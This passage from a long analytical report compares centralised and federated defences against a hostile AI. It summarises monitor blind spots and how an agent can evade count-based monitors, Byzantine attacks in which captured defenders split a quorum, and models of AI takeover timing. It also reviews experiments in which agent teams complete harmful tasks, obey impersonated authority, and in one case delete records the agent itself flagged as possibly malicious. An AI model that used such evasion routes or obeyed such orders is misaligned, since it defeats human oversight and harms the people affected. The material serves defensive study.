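The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first does not. With r = 0.2, ten monitors are worth about 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than five. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of five monitors that all read the same audit log. The fifth adds almost nothing, because an intruder who falsifies the log defeats all five.

Shared errors slow detection but do not make it impossible. Detection is impossible when the misbehaviour leaves no trace in anything the monitors observe. Nagaraj and Lee describe monitors that count a coding agent's destructive operations but do not check what those operations target. The agent can keep the count constant while switching from deleting scratch files to deleting the main version of a program. Adding more monitors of the same kind would not reveal the switch, but a single monitor that checks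 the targets could catch it. Having the monitors check at different times would not help either, because the blind spot is always there.

The model also shows how much tolerating captured monitors slows detection. If a system averages its monitors' readings, one captured monitor can shift the average by any amount. Taking the median (the middle reading) withstands capture of fewer than half the monitors. But with honest readings, the median's variance is π/2 times the average's, so detection takes about 57% longer.

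In one formal model, a federation of monitors that share all their observations can detect an attack as well as a central station that collects everything, because each monitor has the same information as the station. The monitors have to pool their information, but not their authority. The proof assumes a simple system with well-behaved random noise and complete sharing. Monitors that communicate only with their neighbours can approach the central station's performance but generally can't match it.

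### How four traitors could split the rest

In the example so far, every defender sees the same count of votes. A command can keep that count. In a federation with no trusted counter, a captured defender can tell one neighbour that it approves an order and another that it refuses.

The classic analysis of this problem is *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may say anything. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

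With three generals and one traitor, no solution exists if messages are unsigned. The commander sends orders to two lieutenants, Anna and Boris. Anna is told to attack, but Boris tells her that he was ordered to retreat. Either Boris is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and Anna cannot tell which. She has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. If the commander is the traitor and did tell Boris to retreat, Boris is in the same position as Anna and has to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

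The same limit applies to larger groups. If nine generals could cope with three traitors, then three generals could each act as three of the nine and cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Agreement among n generals with f traitors therefore requires n to be at least 3f + 1. Lamport and colleagues give a procedure that works whenever this holds. Each lieutenant passes on what he heard from the commander, the others pass on what they heard from him, and after enough rounds everyone adopts the majority value.

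Ten defenders can therefore tolerate three traitors, since 3 × 3 + 1 = 10, but they would need thirteen members to tolerate four. Suppose that four of the ten are captured. They send three of the honest defenders a proposal to isolate a data centre, send the other three a proposal to keep it running, and vote for both. Each honest group counts its own three votes plus the traitors' four, reaches the quorum of seven, and acts on its proposal. Three traitors could not cause this split, because the two proposals would need four honest votes each, and the seven honest defenders vote only once each.

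An adversary who captures four defenders can either stop the federation from acting or set its honest members against each other, so the 1.3% chance that four or more fall covers both outcomes. Setting the honest members against each other may do more damage, since three of them could be wiping machines that the other three are trying to protect.

The theorem assumes that each message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that defenders can tell when a message is missing. An adversary can attack these assumptions too. To detect a missing message, defenders need a known maximum delay for messages and clocks that stay roughly in step. Lamport and colleagues report that without synchronised clocks or something equivalent, no solution exists even if the traitors do nothing worse than stay silent. A broken line between two defenders also reduces the number of traitors the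 system can tolerate, because the other defenders cannot distinguish it from a traitor. An AI that can jam networks might therefore need to capture fewer than four defenders.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove the two-thirds requirement. Under the same assumptions about delivery and timing, loyal generals can then agree however many traitors there are. If the commander signs "attack" for Anna and "retreat" for Boris, Anna and Boris can compare the orders and see that he is a traitor. In the ten-defender example, honest members who forward every signed vote would discover that four members had voted for both proposals. Orders would also need serial numbers, so that nobody could reuse an old signature. But four captured members could still block a quorum of seven by refusing to approve a genuine order.

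Agreement also takes time. Any method that tolerates f traitors must pass some messages through f + 1 steps. Ten defenders using the unsigned procedure to tolerate three traitors might need four steps and up to 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages. Software could do this very quickly, but it could take hours if each owner wanted a person to check every step.

Agreement does not make a decision correct. The procedure can ensure that every honest defender uses the same report, but if that report is false, they will all act on it. Lamport and colleagues recommend several separate sources for important information, such as several radars in a missile defence system, as well as a procedure for agreeing on what they show. They consider a majority vote safe because a few traitors can change the result only when loyal members are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad.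 This is too optimistic for a defence against a hostile AI, since honest defenders may be evenly divided because someone has fed half of them false reports.

### When a guarded hub is the better design

If two loyal generals can communicate only through a traitor, no procedure can guarantee that they agree. A star, in which every defender connects only to one hub, is the worst layout in this respect.

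Albert, Jeong and Barabási showed a similar weakness in networks in 2000. Networks held together by a few highly connected hubs tolerate random failures well but are fragile when an attacker targets the hubs. The result applies when the attacker knows which nodes are hubs and nobody guards them more heavily than the rest. A random failure in an eleven-node star would hit the hub one time in eleven, but an attacker who can see the layout would choose it every time.

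Economists who let the defender design the network and choose which nodes to protect often reach the opposite conclusion. *Network design and defence* (Dziubinski and Goyal, 2013) models a Designer who pays to build links between nodes and to protect some of them, and an Adversary who then chooses which nodes to attack. A successful attack removes the node. If protection is affordable and reliable, the Designer builds a sparse network and protects either the centre or every node. If protection is expensive compared with links, the Designer builds a dense network in which all nodes have similar positions.

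For example, suppose there are eleven nodes, the Adversary can destroy any four unguarded ones, and the Designer wants all the survivors to stay connected. A star needs only ten links. If a perfect guard protects the hub, the Adversary can remove only outer nodes, and the other seven nodes stay connected. Without guards, every node needs at least five links, because the Adversary could isolate a node with only four by destroying its neighbours. The network then needs at least 28 links, and 28 are enough if the Designer arranges them well. The guarded star is therefore cheaper if one guard costs less than 18 links.

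Goyal and Vigier (2014) add contagion, so that an adversary who wins at one node can spread through the network. They still find that in a wide range of circumstances the best design is a star with all the defence at its centre. In other circumstances, networks with several hubs or separate parts do better. Which design is best depends on how attack and defence resources determine who wins a fight, how the network's value changes with its size, and how many resources each side has.

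The cost of links also matters in *Strategic network disruption and defence* (Hoyer and De Jaegher, 2016), where the attacker deletes either nodes or links. When links are cheap, the best design puts every node in a similar position. When links are expensive, the best design depends on the attack. If the attacker deletes links, it is a star. If the attacker deletes nodes, it is a smaller, stronger network that leaves some nodes out. Digital links between defenders cost little, which favours the symmetric design, but the legal agreements and security checks they require may be expensive.

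The case for a star network is weaker for a command than for a communications network. In Dziubinski and Goyal's model, losing the hub cuts off the other nodes but leaves them otherwise unharmed. When a command is captured, its connections stay intact, and ten honest defenders start carrying out the adversary's orders. Goyal and Vigier's model is closer to this case because its attacker spreads from node to node. But guarding the hub does little against an official who already works there, so their result supports a star only for a defender who trusts the people and machines at its centre.

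Contagion can also be a reason to divide the network. The ten-defender example assumed that captures were independent, but a captured defender may hold its neighbours' passwords or send them poisoned updates. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a cascade keeps growing if each compromise causes more than one further compromise on average. At an average of 1.5, the cascade spreads through the system. Cutting the system into two isolated halves lowers the average to 0.75 and the cascade dies out, but the halves can no longer help each other.

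When each owner in a network pays for its own security, owners have little reason to spend money protecting one another. Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal show in *Contagion Risk and Network Design* that, against an intelligent attacker, this can lead owners to buy too little protection when security is expensive and too much when it is cheap. Splitting the network into equal parts helps in the first case. In the second, the remedy is to split it into two unequal parts and sacrifice some nodes. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes*, by Janus, Skomra and Dziubiński, considers networks in which corrupt members help the attacker. It also starts from the inefficiency of leaving protection to individual members, and looks to careful network design to reduce it.

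This is a weakness of federations, but correcting it takes less power than a unified command has. An authority that could require every owner to meet a security standard, or decide which networks may connect, would solve most of the problem even if it could not order any defender to act. An adversary who captured this authority could weaken the standard, but would still have to attack the defenders one by one.

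### How long a joint decision can take

A quorum that resists capture is no use if it decides too late. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have built a simple model of timing. They ask whether the first powerful, power-seeking AI would disable its rivals and leave a single AI in control, or whether several would survive. The answer in their model depends on three lengths of time:

- Attack time is how long the leading AI needs to plan and carry out an attack.
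- Defence time is how long a rival needs to prepare a defence.
- Lag time is how far the rival's development trails the leader's.

The attack succeeds if attack time is shorter than lag time plus defence time. A rival who can prepare a defence as fast as the leader can prepare an attack therefore still loses, because it starts later. In one numerical case, the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defence 3, each with some random variation. The defence is ready after 18 on average, well before the attack, and the leader wins only about 0.3% of the time. In another case, the lag averages 60, the attack 6 and the defence 3, and the leader wins almost every time.

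Slow joint decisions lengthen defence time. Suppose an attack takes 30 days, and the defenders trail the hostile AI by 20 days and need 5 to prepare. They are ready on day 25. If their owners take a week to agree on a plan, they are ready on day 32, which is too late. A commander who decides in an hour would have prevented this, as would a rule, settled before the attack, that let the defenders' own software collect seven approvals in a few seconds. In the model, the delay is what matters, and a federation suffers from it mainly when its owners have to negotiate during the attack. If the defenders trailed by 60 days, no way of deciding would be fast enough.

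More defenders improve the odds in this model. The leader has to disable every rival to gain sole control, so each extra rival adds another race to win and another demand on its resources. Each AI is also less likely to attack if it doesn't know whether it is in the lead, since a rival might strike first. If the defenders are identical, the extra races are hardly separate, because an attack prepared against one works against the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that different kinds of AI would be harder for one attacker to disable together, but warn that aligning them all by the same method might also be harder.

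The model may favour the defenders more than a real takeover would, because it requires the attacker to beat all of them, whereas Barten and Martin argued that victory in one domain could be enough. In the quorum example, the attacker needs seven defenders to take control of the federation but only four to stop it from acting.

The model also simplifies the AIs' choices. They do not bargain, and a single round of attack and defence decides the outcome. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that it fits a conflict between AIs and humans, which might look more like a conventional war. The model fits best where AI defenders do most of the fighting.

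They do prefer a world with several powerful AIs. If each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, they argue, it is safer to have many AIs, a tenth of them on our side, than to rely on one. They concede that people could still be casualties of a long war among the AIs. The same odds create another difficulty if those AIs are supposed to run a common defence. With nine traitors in every ten members, the group falls far short of the two-thirds loyal membership needed for agreement without signed messages, and the loyal tenth could not reach a quorum of seven in ten by any method. Having some friendly AIs may improve humanity's bargaining position without giving it a working federation.

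Attackers have an advantage partly because it is hard to find every flaw. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein follow earlier work on cybersecurity in expecting attackers to do better when both sides invest little. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, all equally easy to find, and each side finds one. The chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found is 1%. If the defender finds 90, that chance rises to 90%. Ten defenders who divide the search and share their lists of flaws could find 90 much sooner than one defender could, without anyone in command.

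How much delay defenders can tolerate depends on the attack. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of monitoring, defenders succeed only if the time to detect misbehaviour plus the time to react is shorter than the time it takes to cause harm. Their example is an AI trading agent that would drift to a dangerous level of borrowing in 20 seconds. Monitors that check ten times a second detect the drift after about 3.5 seconds, which leaves about 16 seconds to react. That is long enough for a vote among seven programs, but not among seven company directors. If the monitors checked only every 30 seconds, even an instant decision would come too late.

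Some harmful acts, such as sending a payment that nobody can recall, leave no time to intervene. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if such an act is over the moment it begins, and nothing the monitors do changes how often it happens, then adding monitors or speeding up their reactions does not change its probability. This holds for both a single commander and a quorum. Removing the AI's ability to take the action does help, as does adding a waiting period before the action becomes final. A ten-minute waiting period would also give defenders belonging to ten different owners time to vote.

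## Experiments comparing central and distributed command

The capture rates in the formal examples were invented. Experiments with teams of AI agents measure a simpler quantity, how often a team fails at its task when one agent gives the orders and when the agents divide the work among themselves. The experiment closest to a defence against hostile AI is in *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026). Over 900 short games, it compared three ways of organising four simulated defenders guarding a small region against AI-directed intruders.

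### How the game works

The arena is a flat square, 100 units on a side. Two or four intruders start about 90 units from the defended region and have 40 seconds to enter it. If one enters, this counts as a breach and the game ends. A defender destroys an intruder by touching it, but the touch also removes the defender from the game. Each defender sees only a 60-degree wedge reaching 35 units ahead, so the team has to search for intruders as well as chase them.

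A language model chooses a task for each agent once a second, and conventional control software steers the agent. In the main study, both sides used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost Google model. A defender can pursue an intruder, hold one of four stations around the region, or scout one of 16 parts of the arena. It records where it last saw each intruder and how fast the intruder was moving, and adds its teammates' radio reports. When two reports about the same intruder differ, it keeps the newer one.

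The three teams turn these lists into tasks in different ways. In the commander team, one defender's language model reads that defender's list, along with forecasts of when each intruder will arrive and how soon each defender could reach it. The model then assigns a task to each of the four defenders. The orders go out by radio, the other defenders relay them, and each defender follows the newest order it receives. The commander also fights, so the team can lose it during a game. If that happens, the next defender in line takes over and plans from its own list.

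In the independent team, each defender scores its possible tasks with a fixed formula, which its language model can adjust a little, and takes the task with the highest score. The consensus team uses the same formula and language model, but its defenders use the scores as bids in an auction meant to stop two of them from taking the same task.

### How the auction settles conflicts

A defender's bid for a task is the task's value minus its cost. For pursuing an intruder, the main terms are

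value = 1.2 + priority × urgency × opportunity

cost = 0.15 × distance/25 + 0.5/(1 + active teammates)

Urgency rises towards 1 as the intruder gets closer to the region. Opportunity is 1 if the defender can catch the intruder in time, and falls to 0.25 if it would arrive much too late. The second part of the cost covers the loss of the defender, which counts for more when few defenders are left. The cost also includes small penalties for old information and for switching tasks.

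Suppose that defenders A and B both know of two intruders. The first will arrive in 20 seconds and has an urgency of 0.75. The second will arrive in 40 seconds and has an urgency of 0.6. A is 25 units from the first intruder and B is 50 units from it. Both are 50 units from the second, and either defender could catch either intruder in time. With three active teammates and medium priority, A bids 1.2 + 0.75 − 0.15 − 0.125 = 1.675 for the first intruder and B bids 1.525. Each bids 1.375 for the second. Without an auction, both would chase the first intruder and leave the second unopposed. In the auction, B learns that A has outbid it and takes the second intruder.

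The auction works without an auctioneer. Ten times a second, defenders within radio range exchange what they know about the highest bids. Each defender acts on the result once its own record has stayed the same for three rounds. The auction restarts every second.

The language model can change the bids only within limits. It picks one of four sets of weights, marks each intruder as low, medium or high priority, and names up to three preferred tasks, which each get a bonus of 0.2. Even a low-priority pursuit keeps its basic value of 1.2, so the model cannot make its defender ignore an intruder altogether.

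### Who let the intruders through

Each team played 60 games under each of five network conditions, using the same 30 sets of starting positions once with two intruders and once with four.

| Network condition | Commander: games with a breach | Consensus | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 15 (25%) | 9 (15%) | 14 (23%) |
| 30% of messages lost at random | 14 (23%) | 10 (17%) | 15 (25%) |
| The same average loss, in bursts | 21 (35%) | 9 (15%) | 19 (32%) |
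| Short radio range | 26 (43%) | 8 (13%) | 21 (35%) |
| False reports from one defender | 22 (37%) | 12 (20%) | 16 (27%) |

Across the four conditions without false reports, intruders got through in 32% of games against the commander team, 15% against the consensus team and 29% against the independent team. The gap between the commander and consensus teams was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 24). The commander team did no better than the independent team, whose defenders did not coordinate. The difference between those two teams was 3 points (interval −5 to 11).

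Almost all of the consensus team's advantage came from games with four intruders, where its breach rate was 23% and the other two teams' rates were above 50%. With two intruders, the independent team had the fewest breaches, 4 in 120 games against 8 for the consensus team, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Coordination matters less when there are twice as many defenders as intruders, since two defenders can chase the same intruder and still leave two for the other.

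The consensus and independent teams differ only in the auction, which makes this the cleanest comparison in the study. The auction lowered the breach rate by 14 points (interval 6 to 22). On the ideal network, Ullah and colleagues checked once a second and found two or more independent defenders on the same task in 68% of checks, but never found this in the consensus team. Over the four conditions without false reports, a known intruder had no pursuer 42% of the time in the independent team and 13% in the consensus team.

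The commander team's result is harder to interpret. The team divided up the known intruders almost as well as the auction did, leaving them without a pursuer 14% of the time, but it had trouble finding intruders. Only 16 of the 39,077 tasks that the commander's model assigned were scouting, and its defenders mostly waited at their stations. Intruders went unseen 59% of the time, compared with 41% against the consensus team.

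That looks like a fault in the model's tactics more than in central command. The formula used by the other two teams assigns a value to scouting, so their defenders scouted whether or not a language model suggested it. A fair test of centralisation alone would have included a team whose central station collected every defender's list and ran the same formula, but the study had no such team.

In another experiment, which used the low-cost model, Ullah and colleagues gave the consensus team's models much more control, letting them set all 12 weights in the formula and reduce the value of pursuing an intruder to nothing. The auction stayed the same, but breaches rose from 15% to 53% of games, 21 points more than the commander team's rate (interval 12 to 29). The consensus team's earlier success therefore depended on both the auction and a good formula that people had written in advance.

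### Lost messages

Losing messages at random made little difference to any team, because defenders send updates ten times a second and the next update soon replaces a lost one. When the same proportion of messages was lost in bursts, the commander team's breach rate was 10 points higher, but the interval runs from −6 to +26, so this could be chance. The consensus team's rate did not change.

A short radio range did the most damage. Defenders could talk directly only within 15 units of each other, and their stations were 11 to 18 units apart. The commander team's breach rate rose by 18 points (interval 1 to 36), while the consensus team's fell by 2. The difference between these changes is 20 points (interval 2 to 38). This is the study's best evidence that communication failures harm a team with a commander more than one that uses an auction.

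The cause was undelivered orders. In the records, only 61% of the orders that would have changed a defender's task reached that defender. In one game, the commander ordered a defender to chase an intruder, but no teammate was close enough to relay the order. The team lost its commander after 32.2 seconds. The defender that had been out of contact took command and began chasing another intruder, which earlier orders had also failed to stop. That intruder entered the region about a second later.

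The consensus team was more scattered. Its four defenders formed a single connected group in only 14% of communication rounds, compared with 61% for the commander team, and two or more of them took the same task in 27% of checks. But a defender cut off from the rest could still score its own options and act on them. The commander's subordinates couldn't, although an engineer could easily have each one use the formula whenever orders stop arriving. The result is therefore evidence against subordinates that can only wait for orders, which a unified command doesn't require.

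### False reports, but no seizure

In the false-report condition, one defender was compromised. From the moment it first saw an intruder, it told its teammates that the intruder was 10 units further back than it really was. Nobody checked its reports against anyone else's, because the rule was to keep whichever report was newer. The commander accepted at least one false position in 55 of 60 games.

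The false reports raised the commander team's breach rate by 12 points, the consensus team's by 5 and the independent team's by 3, but the data do not establish that the commander team was more vulnerable. The interval for its increase runs from −4 to +27 points, and the interval for the difference between its increase and the consensus team's runs from −15 to +28. With four intruders, the breach rate rose more for the consensus team (13 points) than for the commander team (7 points). The intruder whose position the reports falsified was the one that got through in only 7 of the commander team's 22 games with a breach.

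Ullah and colleagues' experiment tests corruption by misinformation. It includes no false orders, so it does not show what happens when an adversary seizes or impersonates the command. The researchers always chose the compromised defender from the three that were not the commander. If the commander fell, a compromised defender could inherit its role, but it would still command honestly, because it falsified only the reports it sent and kept the true positions for itself.

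The auction's test was equally easy, because the compromised defender lied about intruders but bid honestly. A captured defender could instead have bid high for the most urgent intruder and then let it pass while its teammates chased the others, and the auction has no check against this.

### A better commander

Ullah and colleagues then replaced the commander's model with OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol and changed nothing else. On the ideal network, breaches fell from 15 games in 60 to 8, a drop of 12 percentage points that could be due to chance (the interval runs from a drop of 26 to a rise of 3). With false reports, breaches fell from 22 to 4, a drop of 30 points (interval 18 to 42). The stronger commander still accepted a false position in 41 of the 60 games, so it did not succeed by rejecting every false report. It may have assigned defenders well enough that a position error of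 10 units mattered less.

The stronger model also nearly eliminated the difference between central and distributed command. With an ideal network, four intruders got past the commander team in 8 of 30 games, and past a consensus team whose models had full control of their bids in 7. Ullah and colleagues did not test the stronger consensus team on a bad network, so it is unknown whether the auction would keep its advantage there. The intruders used the low-cost model throughout, so the stronger commander's results are a poor guide to defence against a hostile AI of equal ability.

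A last set of games, only five for each team and condition, revealed a weakness in both arrangements. Birds and civilian drones joined the intruders in the air, and the defenders' models received a picture of each object. At first the stronger model told them apart well. Its consensus team destroyed all 20 intruders and its commander team destroyed 14. Then the pictures of the intruders were replaced with pictures of drones built from stuffed birds, some of them visibly held in a person's hand. The consensus team destroyed 4 of 20 and the commander team 2. The auction did not help because all four bidders used the same model and made the same mistake, which is a common-cause failure. Adding one sentence to the instructions, warning that some intruders might be disguised as birds, raised both teams' scores to 14. The warning helped the low-cost model much less.

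### Where a centre did better

Two earlier studies, both cited by Ullah and colleagues, are more favourable to central direction. Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models*, tested four ways of planning for teams of 4 to 32 simulated robots that move or lift boxes:

- One central model plans for every robot.
- Each robot has its own model, and the models take turns talking until one of them declares the plan final.
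- The models talk in the same way but start from a central model's draft.
- A central model makes a plan, each robot's model checks its own part, and the centre plans again until nobody objects.

The last design did best on all four tasks and the leaderless conversation did worst. On one box-moving task, the last design succeeded in 82.5% of runs and the conversation in 25%, according to the survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025). The models in the conversation often repeated each other or kept proposing the same action, and a run counted as a failure if they talked for too long. The purely central planner was competitive when there were few robots but became much worse as the team grew. It also made mistakes, such as planned collisions, that a robot checking its own part of the plan could catch.

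These results come from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which could handle only much shorter texts than current models can, so long conversations might be less of a problem today. The value of letting subordinates object probably depends less on the model. But the winning design requires every robot to agree, so in a contest a single captured robot could block agreement by objecting forever, just as one member could block a quorum of ten out of ten.

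In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving each structure the same computing budget. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, programming, and planning in Minecraft. The researchers estimated how much extra work came from errors and failed coordination, with a single agent set at 1.

| Structure | Error amplification | Tasks completed |
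|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Coordinator plus direct contact between agents | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Agents debating as equals | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% |

Independent agents failed 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single agent's 53%, so the error amplification figure of 17.2 does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Error amplification also had no significant effect on performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams. Teams with a coordinator had a lower error amplification figure than teams that debated, but they did not complete more tasks.

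The best arrangement depended on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can study different documents at the same time, a coordinator raised performance by 81% over a single agent, and debate raised it by 75%. In the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Finding flaws in many separate programs is more like the financial analysis, while following one intruder through a network may be more like the Minecraft tasks.

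A coordinator can limit errors by checking work before using it. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a job split among agents that make mistakes independently, where the whole job fails if any mistake goes uncaught. With four agents and a 5% chance of a mistake in each part, the job fails 18.5% of the time. If the coordinator catches three out of four mistakes, the failure rate falls to 4.9%. This benefit depends entirely on the coordinator's checks, and a captured coordinator could let every mistake through or add its own.

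### Why the results differ

| | Ullah and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Guarding a region for 40 seconds | Moving and lifting boxes | Research, planning, office work and programming |
| Opponent | AI-directed intruders | None | None |
| What agents know | What they or their teammates have seen | The whole environment | What they find as they work |
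| How equals agree | Auction with a fixed formula | Taking turns to talk | Rounds of debate |
| Communication | Unreliable in some games | Reliable | Reliable |

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. All three found problems with agents that do not coordinate or that coordinate only by talking. The consensus team avoided those problems because it assigned tasks by algorithm rather than by conversation. Ullah and colleagues' commander lacked what made a central coordinator useful in the other two studies. It did not check reports against each other, and its subordinates could not tell it that a plan was bad.

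Communication also matters, because a commander on a jammed network lacks two advantages that Chen and colleagues' central planner had, which were complete information and instructions that always arrived. An intelligent opponent will try to jam the network. Ullah and colleagues' experiments included lost messages, but the losses followed a fixed random pattern regardless of what the intruders did, so the experiments did not test deliberate jamming.

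### From a flat arena to a real defence

The teams in this simplified game start from the same positions and face the same kind of opponent, so the game isolates the effect of adding an auction more clearly than a real attack would. The results support two mechanisms that should also hold outside the game: uncoordinated defenders duplicate work and leave gaps, and orders that must cross a broken network arrive late or not at all. The percentages will not carry over. Even a longer time limit would change them, because half of the four-intruder games without a breach ended with an intruder still alive, and most of those intruders were still approaching.

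The game also simplifies time by pausing while the language models respond. A commander's decision took a median of 2.0 seconds with the low-cost model and 5.7 seconds with the stronger one, so in real time a commander using the stronger model could have given orders about seven times in 40 seconds instead of forty. Slow models could disrupt the consensus team less, because its formula produces usable bids even when a model fails to answer.

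The consensus team is also not fully a federated defence. Its four members share the same software, the same goal and, in effect, one owner, so they face none of the conflicting incentives and legal limits that hinder cooperation between real owners. A federation of companies would have to agree on the bidding formula before running the auction, and each company would have a reason to argue for a formula that valued its own systems highly.

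The game's largest omission concerns the main objection to unified command, which is that an adversary could capture the commander. The defenders in this game can fail to stop an intruder, but they cannot attack the region they guard, so an adversary who captured their commander could at worst make them useless. The game therefore measures how central command affects coordination, but not most of the harm its capture would do.

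## Experiments on corrupt orders and corrupt reports

An adversary gains little by capturing a command if the subordinates refuse its orders. Torges assumes that machines will obey more reliably than the officers they replace. Researchers have begun to measure how far teams of AI agents comply with harmful instructions, and have also measured how much one dishonest member can sway the rest of a team, including its coordinator.

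### Harmful requests given to a team

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave the same harmful requests to single AI agents and to teams. The researchers tested 13 arrangements of agents and six models on three kinds of work: using a web browser (100 harmful requests), writing code (160) and operating a desktop computer (44). They also gave the agents harmless tasks to check whether the safer arrangements were simply less capable.

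In most of the teams, a coordinator received the user's request, made a plan and passed instructions to the other agents. The coordinator could refuse to plan, or an agent below it could refuse the instructions. If neither refused, the team took some harmful action and either completed the task or failed to finish it. The browser results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were as follows.

| Arrangement | Refusals at planning | Later refusals | Harm begun but not completed | Harm completed | Harmless tasks completed |
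|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 1% | 14% | 10% | 93% |
| Coordinator and one general executor (three versions) | 82–94% | 0–4% | 1–11% | 3–5% | 83–93% |
| Coordinator and two specialists | 40% | 2% | 20% | 38% | 95% |
| Coordinator and three specialists | 43% | 5% | 25% | 27% | 98% |
| Coordinator and four specialists | 45% | 2% | 22% | 31% | 98% |

A coordinator with one executor completed slightly fewer harmful tasks than a single agent did, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Hagag and colleagues suggest that such a coordinator considers the whole request before the executor acts. The number of harmful tasks completed changed much more when the coordinator divided the work among specialists, each limited to some of the actions, such as opening pages, filling in forms, scrolling or clicking.

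Dividing a task hides its purpose from the agents that carry it out. Suppose a user wants to send a fraudulent invoice. One agent opens a website, another types a name and an amount into a form, and a third clicks "send". The third agent receives the same instruction it would for a genuine invoice, so even an agent that reliably refuses to commit fraud has no reason to refuse.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the coordinator still saw the full request and its refusal rate was also lower, at 40% to 45% compared with the single agent's 75%. Hagag and colleagues think that coordinators split up tasks without judging whether they are safe, while specialists judge only their own part, so no agent assesses the whole task.

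The specialist teams also completed slightly more of the harmless tasks than the single agent did. An engineer who chose a design on that measure alone would therefore pick one that completed about three or four times as many harmful tasks.

### How often the lower ranks refused

The coordinators in these tests were honest, and in the browser tests nearly all the refusals came at the planning stage. An adversary who captured the coordinator would remove those refusals. Any refusal would then have to come from the agents below, and the published figures can be used to calculate how often those agents refused the instructions that reached them.

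In the browser tests with four specialists, the GPT-4o coordinator passed 55 of the 100 harmful requests to the specialists, who refused 2 of them. In the coding tests, specialists refused between 42% and 45% of the requests that reached them. An agent usually learns something about what a program does by having to write it, but may learn nothing from clicking a button. In the desktop tests, four specialists refused 9 of the 16 requests that reached them, perhaps because each could look at a picture of the whole screen.

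These rates may understate how often specialists would refuse requests under a captured coordinator. The honest coordinators had already stopped many requests, probably including the most blatant ones, which specialists might also have refused.

Newer models did much better overall. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement, GPT-5-mini at most 5%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7%. Models with weaker safety training completed more harmful tasks when they worked as multiple agents. Qwen3-VL went from 9% as a single agent to 40% with two specialists, and Llama 70B from 27% to 42%. GPT-5.4's one weakness was the desktop tests, where it completed 5 of 44 harmful tasks (11.4%) alone and 7 (15.9%) with a coordinator and one executor. A gap of two tasks is weak evidence of a real difference.

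But GPT-5.4 also refused mostly at the planning stage. In the coding tests with four specialists, its coordinator refused 159 of the 160 requests, and the specialists refused the one that remained. More requests got past the coordinator in one of the browser arrangements, where it gave a single executor a detailed list of steps. The executor received 39 requests, refused 11 and took harmful action on 28, completing 3 of those. GPT-5.4's good overall record is therefore little evidence of how it would behave under a corrupt coordinator, and the results from this browser arrangement are not reassuring.

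### No arrangement was safest everywhere

Hagag and colleagues also compared ways of connecting four specialists. In a chain, each agent works on what the previous one produced. In a mesh, the agents hand work to one another as peers, and none is in charge.

| GPT-4o: harmful tasks completed | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| Coordinator and four specialists | 31% | 18% | 9% |
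| Chain of four | 16% | 43% | 16% |
| Mesh of four | 7% | 21% | 14% |

The team with a coordinator did worst of the three designs in the browser and best in the other two settings. The chain did worst at coding, where the agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the program in turn. By the time a harmful request reached the later agents, it looked like an ordinary specification. Agents in the mesh could see the whole task, which may explain why they refused so often in the browser. But they also completed 81% of the harmless browser tasks, fewer than the other teams.

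Specialists may fail to refuse because they can't see the purpose of their work, but showing them more of the team's work reduced harmful completions only sometimes. When every agent could read the full record of what the team had done and thought, harmful completions in the mesh fell from 21% to 15% for code but rose from 14% to 18% on the desktop. In teams with a coordinator, they rose from 18% to 24% for code and barely changed in the browser. A fuller record can help an agent recognise harm, but also carry out its part in it.

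Hagag and colleagues conclude that no design they tested is safest everywhere. In a summary on LessWrong, they write that they had expected the effects at least to go in the same direction across settings, and that they cannot fully explain why the direction varied. They searched a limited set of designs, so a better one may exist. Small differences in their tables deserve caution because AI judges scored the runs, and a spot check of a tenth of the remaining logs found errors in 7%, which the researchers corrected.

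### Orders from a false or hidden superior

If agents accept orders from anyone who sounds official, an impersonator can command them without capturing the coordinator. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested impersonation and five other kinds of attack on teams of four specialists in education, law, finance, health care and news. The ten models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. When a malicious request falsely claimed to come from someone in authority, the agents carried it out about 80% of the time, and having a coordinator made little difference.

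Kavathekar and colleagues attribute this to deference to authority. But teams with a coordinator carried out malicious instructions at about the same rate when the user claimed no authority, so the agents may have obeyed anyone. One agent said that an order to delete all of a school's quiz records might be malicious, then deleted them. Signed orders would stop users from impersonating an authority, however obedient the agents were.

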